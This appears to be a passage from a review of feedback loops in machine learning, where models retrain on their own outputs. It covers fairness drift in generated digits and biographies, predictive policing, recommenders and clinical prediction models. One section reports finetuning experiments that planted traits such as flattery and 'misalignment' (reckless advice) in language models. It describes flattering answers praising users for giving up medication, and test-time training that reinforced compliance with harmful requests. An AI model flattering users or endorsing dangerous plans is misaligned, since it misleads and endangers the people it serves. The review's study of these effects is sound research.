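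Each model in the digit chains looked nearly perfect when scored against its predecessor's labels, much as the bank's model did when scored against old approvals, because such a score counts only the errors that are new in that generation. On the handwritten digits, the equalised-odds difference stayed below 6 points on average when measured against the predecessor's labels, but grew to more than 20 when measured against the original labels. A team that tolerated 6 points at each release would have missed this growth unless it also tested every release on a fixed reference set from outside the loop.

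Wyllie and colleagues then used original examples for half of the training data. To imitate people who react to a model, they picked these examples so that each combination of group and label was as common as in the previous classifier's predictions. The original examples stabilised the chain even though each classifier influenced which ones the next received. On the handwritten digits, accuracy now stayed close to 93% for all 40 generations.

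In another test, every image generator trained only on original pictures, but the classifiers still trained on labels from earlier models, and accuracy declined. Human-made pictures or text therefore can't fully prevent the decline when a model supplies the labels.

### How far copying can inflate a bias

*Data Feedback Loops* gives a ceiling for mixtures of this kind. In each round, people add m labelled examples to the dataset and the current model labels k more. The bias can be any chosen statistic, such as the share of women whom a system tags as nurses. Let δ be the most by which a model's bias can differ from the bias of the data it learned from. The paper proves that, on average over many runs, the bias of the deployed model never moves away from that of the original human data by more than

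δ × (m + k) / m

To derive this ceiling, let λ = k/(m + k) be the share of new labels that the model assigns, and suppose that the training data have settled at an excess bias of B. The model adds at most δ. If it adds the full δ, its labels have an excess of B + δ, while people's labels have none. The bias stays at B if B = λ(B + δ), which gives B = λδ/(1 − λ). The model's own excess, B + δ, is then δ/(1 − λ), which equals the expression above. The ceiling is 2δ if people supply half of the new labels and 10δ if they supply a tenth. If they supply none, as in the fully synthetic chains, there is no ceiling.

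The ceiling is reassuring only when δ is small, and δ depends on how the model turns probabilities into labels. The paper's example is a set of photographs of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, who look the same in the pictures. A model can be perfectly calibrated on this set (its probabilities match the true frequencies) and still amplify the bias. If it always outputs the more likely label, it tags everyone as a nurse, and the share of nurses rises to 83% once the dataset has doubled in size. If it instead draws labels at random according to its probabilities, the share stays at 67%. But random labels are right for only 56% of the photographs (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), compared with 67% when everyone is labelled a nurse, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will choose the method that amplifies the bias.

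Classifiers that fit their training set perfectly tend to reproduce its label frequencies among pictures they can't tell apart, as if they were sampling labels, even though they always output their top answer. Earlier researchers had conjectured this tendency, and the paper uses it to explain why one of its three experiments, on ordinary image classification, stayed stable. In a second experiment, a system that labels people's roles in photographs began with a large δ, and its gender bias increased rapidly over the rounds. In the third, a language model became more toxic and repetitive. The effect was much weaker when the model sampled its words than when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence. Overfitting the model to its training set, which engineers normally try to avoid, made beam search considerably more stable.

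The proof assumes that people keep posting the same kinds of photographs whatever the model does. It therefore covers the growth of a bias in labels but not the erasure that happens when people stop posting.

### When the pictures deteriorate too

In their second setup, Wyllie and colleagues also replaced the image generator in each round. Each new generator trained on its predecessor's pictures, and a new classifier then trained on the new generator's pictures, with labels from the previous classifier. The pictures became useless for training at generation 15 for the handwritten digits, at generation 5 for the house numbers and between generations 1 and 5 for the faces.

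The first section mentioned a minority group that fell to 0% of the output. This happened in this setup on CelebA, where the minority group was men. Men made up about 42% of the original photographs, so even a common group can vanish from a generator's output. But the percentage comes from a classifier applied to 1,000 generated pictures, and by then the faces had deteriorated badly. The classifier may have counted zero men partly because it could no longer recognise them.

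It was hard to predict which group would shrink. The handwritten digits converged on a shape like an 8, and red and green versions stayed about equally common. The house numbers drifted towards a 3, and green digits below 5 came to make up 60% of the output. In the handwritten set, raising the majority's starting share from 50% to as much as 90% had little effect on what the generators eventually produced. In the previous section's sampling theory, by contrast, a pattern's chance of survival equals its original share. That theory leaves out a network's tendency to produce particular shapes, which probably mattered more here.

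The researchers also tried taking all labels from one fixed classifier trained on the original data. On both digit tasks, the resulting models ended up 10 to 20 points less accurate than those with inherited labels, because the fixed classifier could not recognise pictures that had drifted so far, whereas the chain of classifiers adapted to the drift. The models with inherited labels were much less fair, however, with an equalised-odds difference about 60 points larger on the handwritten digits. The models trained on the fixed classifier's labels had ended up giving every picture the same answer, which leaves no gap between groups, so a shrinking gap can mean that a model has stopped working.

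### Resampling to protect small groups

Wyllie and colleagues tested a countermeasure called stratified algorithmic reparation (STAR). It simulates one part of algorithmic reparation, an ethical position that favours redress for past harm over equal treatment. STAR changes which examples enter each training batch, so that every combination of group and label is equally common.

If a batch holds 100 examples and there are two groups and two labels, each of the four combinations has a quota of 25. STAR draws 125 candidates, where the extra 25 are the budget for the intervention. One classifier assigns their labels and another assigns their groups, and STAR then fills the quotas as far as it can. If one combination makes up 8% of the candidates, it supplies only 10 examples. The 15 empty places go to randomly chosen examples, most of which come from the larger combinations. The small combination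 thus rises from 8% to a little over 10%, and such gains can add up over several generations, but a combination with no candidates gets no places.

When only labels passed between generations, STAR made the classifiers fairer on both digit sets and on CelebA. On the handwritten digits it reduced the demographic-parity difference throughout, but the equalised-odds difference began to rise after generation 15. The two measures conflict on this dataset because 70% of green digits and 30% of red ones have the favoured label in the original data. A model that moves towards giving both colours that label equally often must contradict some of the original labels, which counts as an error only if one accepts those labels as fair.

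On FairFace, STAR did not improve fairness. The classifier correctly identified race for about 80% of white faces but only about 45% of the others, although the original set was nearly balanced. The image generator also produced few faces from the other six categories. STAR could not select faces that the generator no longer produced, and the classifier often misidentified those that remained.

Using STAR to train the image generators preserved the balance of groups and labels better than using it only for the classifiers, though it reduced accuracy on some datasets. It also sends examples from small groups through the loop more often, so they gather more wrong labels and may deteriorate faster. When half of the generators' training data was original, applying STAR to the classifiers worked better. The classifiers then shifted the choice of original examples towards balance, and those examples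 still contained the patterns that STAR was meant to protect.

### Gender gaps in generated biographies

Proskurina and colleagues studied the same question in August 2026 using text instead of pictures. They used 27,752 English biographies, the same number for each of 28 professions, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with half a billion parameters. After one round of training on the human biographies, the model wrote new ones, trained on those, and repeated the cycle five times. In the *seeded* version, it completed a biography from the first 30 tokens of a real one (a token is a word or part of a word). In the *few-shot* version, it saw three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one from scratch. The researchers ran each version in two ways. In one, which they call recursive training, each round continued from the latest model. In the other, each round restarted from the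 same earlier model, and only the generated text carried over.

To measure bias, the researchers showed the model 19,600 real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as attorney or paralegal. The bias figures below are root mean squares of the 28 equal-opportunity gaps between men and women, in percentage points, which gives large gaps extra weight. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The first two columns of results come from recursive training, and the last comes from a control run that trained on the human biographies every time.

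| Times trained | Seeded: gap (MMLU) | Few-shot: gap (MMLU) | Human text only: gap (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human text in every run) | 13.18 (42.1) | 13.18 (42.1) | 13.18 (42.1) |
| 2 | 15.84 (42.0) | 16.36 (40.6) | 12.57 (40.3) |
| 3 | 15.37 (39.5) | 18.82 (38.8) | 11.31 (38.2) |
| 4 | 15.90 (35.5) | 15.64 (29.2) | 12.44 (36.3) |
| 5 | 20.37 (33.8) | 13.93 (26.9) | 12.57 (34.6) |
| 6 | 19.38 (32.1) | 13.45 (24.6) | not run |

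In the seeded run the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared gaps. By the last round the model recognised male attorneys as attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female ones, up from 20.5 points after training on human text. It recognised female nurses as nurses 43 points more often than male ones, up from 9. In both cases the loop strengthened a familiar stereotype. But for several of the 28 professions, the gap hardly changed or even shrank.

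### Does fairness fail first?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and that this decline could serve as an early warning. One of their arguments is that perplexity kept improving while the gap grew. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower values are normally better. But they computed it on each round's own training data, so it may have fallen because the generated biographies were losing variety and becoming easier to predict. Measuring perplexity on a fixed set of human text would have been a fairer test.

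The MMLU scores don't clearly support the claimed order either. In the seeded run, the score fell by 10 points, more than half of its original margin over guessing. The largest jump in the gap, from 15.90 to 20.37, came after MMLU had lost 6.6 points. An engineer watching both numbers would have had reason to worry about general ability first.

In the control run, training five times on human biographies lowered MMLU to 34.6, almost as low as the 33.8 reached with seeded text. The loss of general knowledge in the seeded run was therefore mostly a result of training repeatedly on a narrow set of biographies. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 in the control run, while all 20 measurements on generated text, across the four settings, were higher than any control measurement. This is good evidence that the generated text raised the gap, but it doesn't show what fails first.

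The runs that restarted each time provide the best support for an early warning. In the seeded version, the first round of generated text raised the gap from 13.18 to 17.51 without any loss on MMLU. In the few-shot version, the gap reached 19.66 in the fourth round, while accuracy at naming professions rose from 80% to 83% and MMLU fell by less than 3 points, so that model would have passed a test of average accuracy.

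In the few-shot recursive run, by contrast, the gap peaked at 18.82 and then fell to 13.45, close to where it had started. By then the model was guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy at naming professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. The gap for attorneys dropped from 44 points to almost nothing in three rounds, probably because a model that can no longer tell attorneys from paralegals treats men and women more alike. Wyllie and colleagues saw the same effect of lost accuracy in their digit experiment. Anyone who uses the gap as a warning signal would have to check accuracy as well.

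Proskurina and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so it is unclear how much of each change is due to chance. In the seeded runs that restarted, the gap went from 17.40 to 14.15 and back to 18.34 in successive rounds, which suggests that swings of 3 or 4 points mean little. Other bias tests also gave conflicting results. In the seeded recursive run, SoFA, a measure of how strongly gender affects the probability of stereotyped statements, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair, the share rose from 57.8% to 61.3% and then fell to 55.6%.

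One human-written biography in the paper describes a dietitian who teaches Pilates, doesn't believe in diets and is raising four children as "foodies". By the fifth round, the model continued the same opening with a generic clinical career in weight management and credentials that don't fit together. A single example proves little about the whole set, but this one shows more directly than the averages how text can lose variety while staying fluent.

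### Traits that mostly fail to grow

The most reassuring results come from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers trained language models on a small set of examples to give them one of seven traits: a mystical tone, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia shares, or "misalignment", which here meant recklessly bad advice, for instance about money. Then they trained each generation on its predecessor's output. Another model scored the answers to 12 prompts per trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than at the start.

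Two of the three training methods train the model to imitate text, either chat answers or free-standing documents. Each round restarted from the original model. With documents, the trait was amplified in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%. With chat answers, amplification depended on tiny details. Superstitious optimism grew sharply when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth round.

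Roe and colleagues then repeated the chat runs in which amplification had occurred. When they kept the first model and changed only the random choices in later rounds, amplification returned in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which concerned hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, it returned in 1 of 170. Most of the original cases were therefore due to chance in a particular run. Larger samples also made the outcome more stable. With 250 or 1,000 generated answers per round, the mystical tone stayed about as strong, and in other runs it lasted for 20 rounds. A harmful trait that persisted in this way would pass to every later generation even if it never grew stronger.

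The third method was direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same question to make a model more likely to give the chosen answer and less likely to give the rejected one. After a first round that planted the trait, the researchers usually took the chosen answer from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. This imitates users who consistently prefer the newest version, although no users took part. When each round started from the previous round's model, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings. The effect ranged from strong for the mystical tone to minimal for misalignment. Superstitious optimism also grew when the rejected answers came from the model just before the latest one instead of the original.

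Preference training can strengthen a trait each round because the chosen answers show it more often than the rejected ones do. Suppose the original model mentions luck in 10% of its answers and the latest model in 30%. Training a new model to imitate the latest one moves it towards 30% but no further. Preference training pushes the model to mention luck more often even if it already does so 30% of the time, and the next round starts from the higher level and pushes again. If each round instead restarts from the original model, a limited amount of training has to raise the rate from 10% each time. When rounds restarted this way, growth mostly vanished. The one exception combined a constant learning rate (the size of each training step) with a large dataset, and there the trait stopped growing after the second round.

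Roe and colleagues think that loss of coherence naturally limits amplification. The superstitious model trained on chat answers eventually replied almost entirely in emojis, which any user would notice. This limit is weaker in preference training, where coherence scores stayed fairly high while sentences became very short. It also seems weak for flattery, since in the rare runs where flattery grew, the answers remained fluent and praised people for plans such as giving up their medication. A trait that makes answers pleasant to read can apparently become much stronger before the answers look broken.

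### Four design choices behind the disagreement

Some of these experiments show biases growing within a few rounds, while others show traits not changing. The first difference between them is whether each round restarts the model or continues training it. Restarting discards what has accumulated in the model but not in the data. It prevented most growth in Roe and colleagues' preference training but helped only partly in the biography experiments. There, the seeded runs peaked at a gap of 18.34 with restarts and 20.37 without, and the few-shot runs ended with a larger gap when they restarted than when they continued. Continuing is not enough to cause growth either, since no trait was clearly amplified when Roe and colleagues trained one model on its own documents without restarting.

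Continuing becomes risky when something also selects among the outputs in a consistent direction. The preference pairs do this explicitly, and a classifier that always outputs the likelier label does it routinely. Even a mild preference for likely words can accumulate over rounds. Proskurina and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.9, which makes probable words slightly more probable than they are under the model's own distribution. If the odds between two possible next words in a biography were 2 to 1, this setting would raise them to 2.16 to 1. If each new model copied its training text perfectly, the odds would reach 3.2 to 1 after five rounds, and the more common word's share would have grown from 67% to 76%. This may explain part of the rising gap, though they didn't test it.

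A study from March 2026 found a related effect in test-time training, in which a model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it receives while in use. The updates strengthened whichever behaviour already dominated, whether that was refusing harmful requests or complying with them.

The third choice, the amount of fresh data, can't be judged from a percentage alone. In Wyllie and colleagues' mixed chain of classifiers, half of the training data was original, and accuracy held steady. People had also written nearly half of the text in the seeded biographies, but the gap still grew. This may be because of what the original data contained. The original digits corrected the classifiers' mistakes. The 30 human-written tokens that open each biography often reveal whether the person is a man or a woman, but the model wrote much of the career that followed, where it can introduce stereotypes about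 professions. Human text like this lets the model repeat its bias and contains little that would correct it.

The last choice is what the researchers measured. Roe and colleagues measured traits that the original model lacked until it was trained on them, in some runs with as few as a couple of dozen examples. An imperfect copy made from that same original model will tend to fall back towards its ordinary behaviour, so the trait fades. Gender stereotypes were present from the start. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a gap of 10.32 before it was given any biographies in the experiment. When such a model copies imperfectly, it can return to its original behaviour and so regain the bias. The starting model thus acts like the stable signal in Hardt's theory, except that here the signal is biased. The measures also differ in sensitivity. A gap between groups can widen while average behaviour stays the same, and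 a threshold of 15 points on a trait score will miss a slow drift.

Neither of the two text experiments tested an important case, in which a model that already has a bias goes through repeated rounds of preference training and the people who rate its answers share that bias. Proskurina and colleagues studied a bias that the model already had, but they did not use preference training. Roe and colleagues did use it, but with traits that they had put into the model themselves.

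## Policing, recommendation and clinical prediction systems

Unlike the experiments on generated images and biographies, studies of policing, recommendation and medicine include the people a deployed model affects, but they often assume how those people behave instead of observing it. Many start from real records, such as a city's drug arrests or a hospital's admissions, and simulate how a model would have changed later records. The researchers must decide how many extra crimes an officer finds in a targeted street, or how often a doctor acts on a warning, and the result can depend heavily on those decisions. Studies that observe a system in use avoid this problem, but they seldom follow a model through many generations.

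### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied drug crime in Oakland, California, because they could compare police records with non-police data. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was roughly uniform across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 police records were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

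Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to see which squares of the city map it would have flagged for extra patrols each day in 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. This widely cited result is evidence that a model can carry a bias from police records into patrol plans. It does not involve a loop, because nobody patrolled the flagged squares and the predictions created no new data.

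Lum and Isaac produced the loop in a second simulation, in which they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and included the extra crimes in the data for later days. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted squares and elsewhere then grew steadily larger than it was without the extra crimes. But the 20% is an assumption. Lum and Isaac plausibly suggest that officers under pressure to be productive might look for more arrests, but they did not measure whether Oakland's officers did.

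Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests and does not predict drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included reported incidents that led to no arrest, and that reports are uneven too, because some communities call the police more readily than others. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they could check the police records against a health survey. These answers deal well with bias in the starting data but are weaker on the feedback loop, because victims don't necessarily report more burglaries when a patrol is nearby. In the urn model, residents' reports stopped the runaway feedback, although some bias remained.

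### Simulated cities

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (2022), in *Bias in Algorithms*, used invented crime data for its simulations, so it knew the true pattern of crime, which nobody knows for Oakland. In one simulation, two districts had the same true crime rate, but one started with 80% of the patrols and the other with 20%. When the agency allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 80 to 20, because four times as many patrols found four times as much crime. When it used naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method, all patrols went to a single district after about 40 weeks.

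Naive Bayes ended up sending every patrol to one district even when the districts had equal crime and began with equal patrols. Chance determined which district, with district 1 getting all the patrols in five of ten runs and district 2 in the other five. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. The agency's explanation is that machine learning models can respond too strongly to random differences in their data. Regularisation, which keeps predictions from becoming extreme, had some success in preventing this.

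Historical records had more influence in a larger simulation with 25 neighbourhoods, where most patrols went to the few with the highest predicted crime. All 25 had the same true crime rate, but five had higher rates in the old records. After a year, predicted crime had risen in those five and fallen in the others.

The agency assumed that a police visit makes detecting a crime five times as likely and that no human checks the predictions, though it acknowledges that in practice people would interpret and question them. The feedback was weaker when residents of both districts reported crimes at equal rates. But if crime rates were similar and residents of one district reported crimes more than twice as readily, the district with less crime could end up with most of the patrols.

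*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places where past crimes cluster. The simulation used crime records from Baltimore and covered 300 days from January 2019. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, and two officers had a 75% chance. In half of the eight scenarios, residents also reported 40% of crimes. Only crimes that were detected or reported entered the data for the next day's patrols.

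Feedback developed under hot-spot policing too. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it had the smallest gap in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods. By the last day, however, a hot-spot method that used at least a year of records was detecting the most crime in six scenarios. In some cases the bias led to more policing of white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse in the long run. But not all their measures show PredPol changing fastest. In five scenarios, the gap in police share changed fastest under hot-spot policing based on the previous month's records.

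The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crime that occurred, so it can't detect bias already in those records. It does weaken the case for the common remedy of dropping prediction software and returning to maps of past crime, because patrols would still influence the data that determine where later patrols go.

### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known evidence against the claim that predictive policing is biased comes from a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether that day's boxes came from an algorithm or a crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. Lum and Isaac later ran the same algorithm on Oakland's records.

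*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days with the analyst's map and days with the algorithm's map. In the table, the first figure is for analyst days and the second is for algorithm days. The shares in the second column exclude people who were not Black, Latino or white, and the arrest counts for North Hollywood are adjusted because it had fewer algorithm days.

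| Division | Black or Latino share of arrests | All arrests | Arrests inside the boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 80.4% → 80.0% | 1,016 → 1,092 | 33 → 61 | 14.9 → 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 72.4% → 72.4% | 1,614 → 1,531 | 34 → 57 | 7.0 → 5.6 |
| Southwest | 96.1% → 97.3% | 2,840 → 2,702 | 102 → 208 | 10.3 → 10.7 |

The ethnic make-up of arrests hardly changed, and the small differences were well within what chance would produce. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but reported crime also roughly doubled in two of the divisions and more than tripled in Foothill. Brantingham and colleagues therefore think that arrests rose because the algorithm was better at finding places with a lot of crime.

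Police can arrest many more minority residents in the chosen places even if those residents' share of arrests stays the same. In Southwest's boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 on analyst days to 158 on algorithm days, while total arrests in the division fell slightly. Some of the other counts are too small to rule out a moderate shift in shares. In Foothill's boxes, for example, police arrested 2 Black people on analyst days and 9 on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues also point out that the comparison can't show whether the arrests were biased, since a bias affecting both kinds of day equally would not appear as a difference.

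The trial cannot test the effects of many rounds of retraining, because the draw took place every day in the same streets and the algorithm and the analysts therefore worked with the same history of recorded crime. If the algorithm's patrols had gradually skewed those records towards one neighbourhood, the analysts would have chosen more boxes there as well. Arrests would have shifted on both kinds of day, and the comparison would still have shown no difference. To detect such a shift, a police department would have to assign whole divisions to one method for years and keep their records separate.

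The trial also largely lacked one link of the feared loop, the effect of police activity on the training data. The algorithm learned from reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which come mainly from the public, and did not learn from arrests. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be justified if a force trains its algorithm on arrests or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

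Another reason for caution is that several people who wrote the original 2015 report on the trial had a financial stake in PredPol, according to *What Works in American Policing*, an overview by the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Brantingham and Mohler both co-wrote the 2015 report.

### Police systems in use

Few outsiders have been able to follow a deployed policing system over time. The Markup (2021) attributes the lack of independent studies to the companies not publishing their raw data. There is some evidence that predictions influenced patrols in Los Angeles. According to Law360 Canada, an audit by the city's inspector general found that police spent 41% more time in predicted areas from 2017 to 2018. But the department had two systems for recording this time, and their figures often differed widely.

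Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. R Street Institute reports that standalone predictive policing has largely receded since then, while similar functions have moved into broader police software. It also describes a 2023 analysis which found that about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, almost never matched reported crime. Strong feedback should make predictions look accurate, because officers find crime where the software sends them. The Plainfield results therefore suggest weak feedback, perhaps because officers ignored the predictions.

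In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess investigated Avon and Somerset Police, a British force that had created at least 23 predictive models. The auditing firm Eticas reviewed performance data for 13 of them and found that most had low precision, meaning many of the people they flagged were flagged wrongly. The force had compared average risk scores for white people and people of colour, but Eticas called the lack of more detailed testing by ethnicity, gender and social background a significant omission. Earlier reviewers could not test the child-protection models because nobody could find their source code or list of variables. Without these, it is hard to tell what changed from one generation to the next.

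Those child-protection models were meant to identify children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. After the police stopped using Bristol City Council's data, council staff noticed that children they considered vulnerable no longer appeared in the results. One worker said that staff knew of exploited girls but did not discuss them because the girls did not "fit". The children disappeared from the results because an attempt to share data between councils failed, not because of a retraining loop. But a later model trained on the cases that staff did discuss would have no examples of those girls.

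In February 2025, Amnesty argued that biased stop-and-search data had set off a feedback loop in British predictive policing, according to a summary in Computer Weekly. The argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement of how successive models changed. Researchers and auditors have observed that police records are uneven and that predictions have some influence on patrols. In these studies, only the simulations show bias growing from one model to the next.

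### When an unseen film counts as unwanted

Recommender systems have a similar gap in their records. A film that the system never shows gets no clicks, so the records look the same as if every user had seen the film and ignored it.

Many recommendation algorithms learn from a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. A filled cell means that the user chose the film, but an empty cell can mean either that the user didn't want it or that the user was never shown it. Bayesian personalised ranking, a common method, learns to rank the films a user has chosen above the others. An empty cell therefore counts against a film even if the user was never shown it, and the next model is even less likely to display it. A platform could avoid this mistake by recording what it displayed as well as what users clicked.

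Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated a feedback loop with a million real film ratings. The ratings came from 4,331 men and 1,709 women. Women made up 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. The researchers tested three algorithms for 20 rounds. In each round, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users chose from the list, and their choices went into the data for the next round.

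Under all three algorithms, the recommended films became more popular on average and the recommendations covered fewer of the available films. The mix of genres in women's profiles also moved towards the initial mix for all users, which men's ratings dominated. Women's profiles moved further from their starting point than men's under every algorithm, but Mansoury and colleagues show the size of this difference only in graphs.

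The simulated users' profiles changed even though their tastes did not. A user's chance of choosing a film depended only on its rank in the list, so a woman who preferred dramas would be more likely to choose an action film if the algorithm ranked it higher. Real users can scroll past a film they don't want, so the result describes people who follow the ranking closely and probably overstates the effect on those who don't.

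The difference between men and women may also come partly from the length of their profiles. The average woman in the data had rated 144 films and the average man 174. If every user added one film per round for 20 rounds, the new films would make up 12% of the average woman's profile but only 10% of the average man's. Her profile would shift more even if the recommendations suited both equally well. Recommendations can therefore dilute the recorded tastes of less active users more, whatever group they belong to.

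The paper's mathematical argument that popularity keeps growing has a similar limitation. It assumes that recommended films are always more popular, by some amount θ, than the films already in the data. Adding K new ratings to D existing ones then raises the average popularity in the data by Kθ/(D + K). With a million existing ratings and 6,000 new ones per round, the increase would be about 0.6% of θ after the first round and 11% of θ after 20 rounds. The increase follows from assuming that θ is positive, so the formula can show how fast the bias grows but can't prove that a particular platform has it.

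Recommendation systems don't always reduce the exposure of small groups. *A Comparative Analysis of Bias Amplification in Graph Neural Network Approaches* (2023) describes a simulated social network with repeated contact suggestions. A minority whose members mostly connected with each other gained an excessive share of exposure under every recommendation method tested. An algorithm has fewer links from which to learn a rare taste scattered among many users, so such a taste is in a weaker position than a small, densely connected group.

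Mansoury and colleagues used a simulation because they had no access to a live platform, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) also cites simulated evidence that popularity bias grows. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's searches, is a real example of one link in such a feedback loop. It consistently overestimated cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many observers blame a change in Google's search suggestions, which began to offer flu-related queries to people who did not have flu. If they are right, a live recommender changed the behaviour that another model used as data. The case does not show whether minority users fare worse over successive generations, which is the part of Mansoury and colleagues' result that most needs testing on a real platform.

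### Warnings that prevent the illness

When doctors act on a hospital model's warnings and prevent the outcome it predicts, as with the readmission model described earlier, retraining can make its forecasts alternate between high and low. Suppose that 100 patients have the same early signs of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, and that 40 of them would develop it without prompt treatment. The model correctly gives each patient a 40% risk. Doctors treat all 100, and only 10 develop shock. A model retrained on these records gives the next patients with the same signs a 10% risk, which may be too low to trigger a warning. If doctors wait for a warning before treating, 40 of the next 100 patients develop shock, and the next retrained model puts the risk at 40% again. The traffic jam forecasts alternated for the same reason, but here every second version of the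 model leaves patients without treatment they need.

The model can look faulty even before anyone retrains it. It predicted 40 cases and the hospital recorded 10, so in a routine check it would appear to overestimate risk. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, note that models prompting the most successful treatment may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy.

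*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates this effect with a published hospital model. The researchers took untreated patients whom the model had flagged and relabelled some of them as treated. They also changed some of these patients' bad outcomes to good ones. Measured accuracy dropped significantly as the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model had not changed. A hospital that blamed the model for the drop might update or abandon it even though it was working well.

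Self-fulfilling predictions of death can also exclude a whole group from a treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. The hospital refuses other transplant patients for the same reason, and by 2025 the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%. ECMO may have improved by then, but the hospital has no records of transplant patients who benefited from it.

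Common accuracy measures can miss this kind of harm, so good accuracy after deployment is not enough to show that a clinical model has helped anyone. One such measure is discrimination, which here means how well a model ranks patients who will die above those who will survive. If a hospital withholds treatment from patients near the top of the ranking, more of them die, and the ranking can look as good as before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes mathematically which models can harm a group of patients without losing discrimination. It also proves that a model whose predicted risks match actual frequencies both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions, because its use has not changed the outcomes.

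### Retraining in intensive care

Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated how much damage a single retraining could do. They simulated the use of models that predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care, with data from 130,000 admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

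| What the hospital does | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney-injury model, then creates a model that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Introduces both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so lower specificity means more false alarms. If treatment saves many high-risk patients, the new records contain survivors who closely resembled the patients who died. A model trained on these records separates the two groups less well. To catch the same share of deaths as before, it has to flag more people who would have survived.

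The second scenario shows that a feedback loop started by one model can harm another. The kidney-injury model changes how doctors treat patients, and those patients' outcomes become training data for the model that predicts death. These data are fresh only in the sense that the new model has not influenced them. A hospital that uses many models may therefore have very few records that no model has affected.

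Other evidence favours regular retraining. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit, using records from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the admission model ranked a randomly chosen admitted patient above one who went home 87.5% of the time on average. Retraining it every six months raised this to 89.3%, and retraining it every three months raised it to 89.2%. But the models ran on past records, so their predictions could not influence who was admitted, and the results show only how much newer data help when there is no feedback. A hospital that retrains a model in daily use would also be exposed to the harm from feedback that Vaid and colleagues measured.

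Evidence from working hospitals is still limited. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that only 2 of its 20 studies had evaluated a tool after deployment, and one of those was an interview study of 16 clinicians. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* reports that most studies of performance over time used research datasets instead of data from deployed models. The paper also compares stored predictions from two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one for readmission and one for suicidal behaviour, with the patients' later outcomes.

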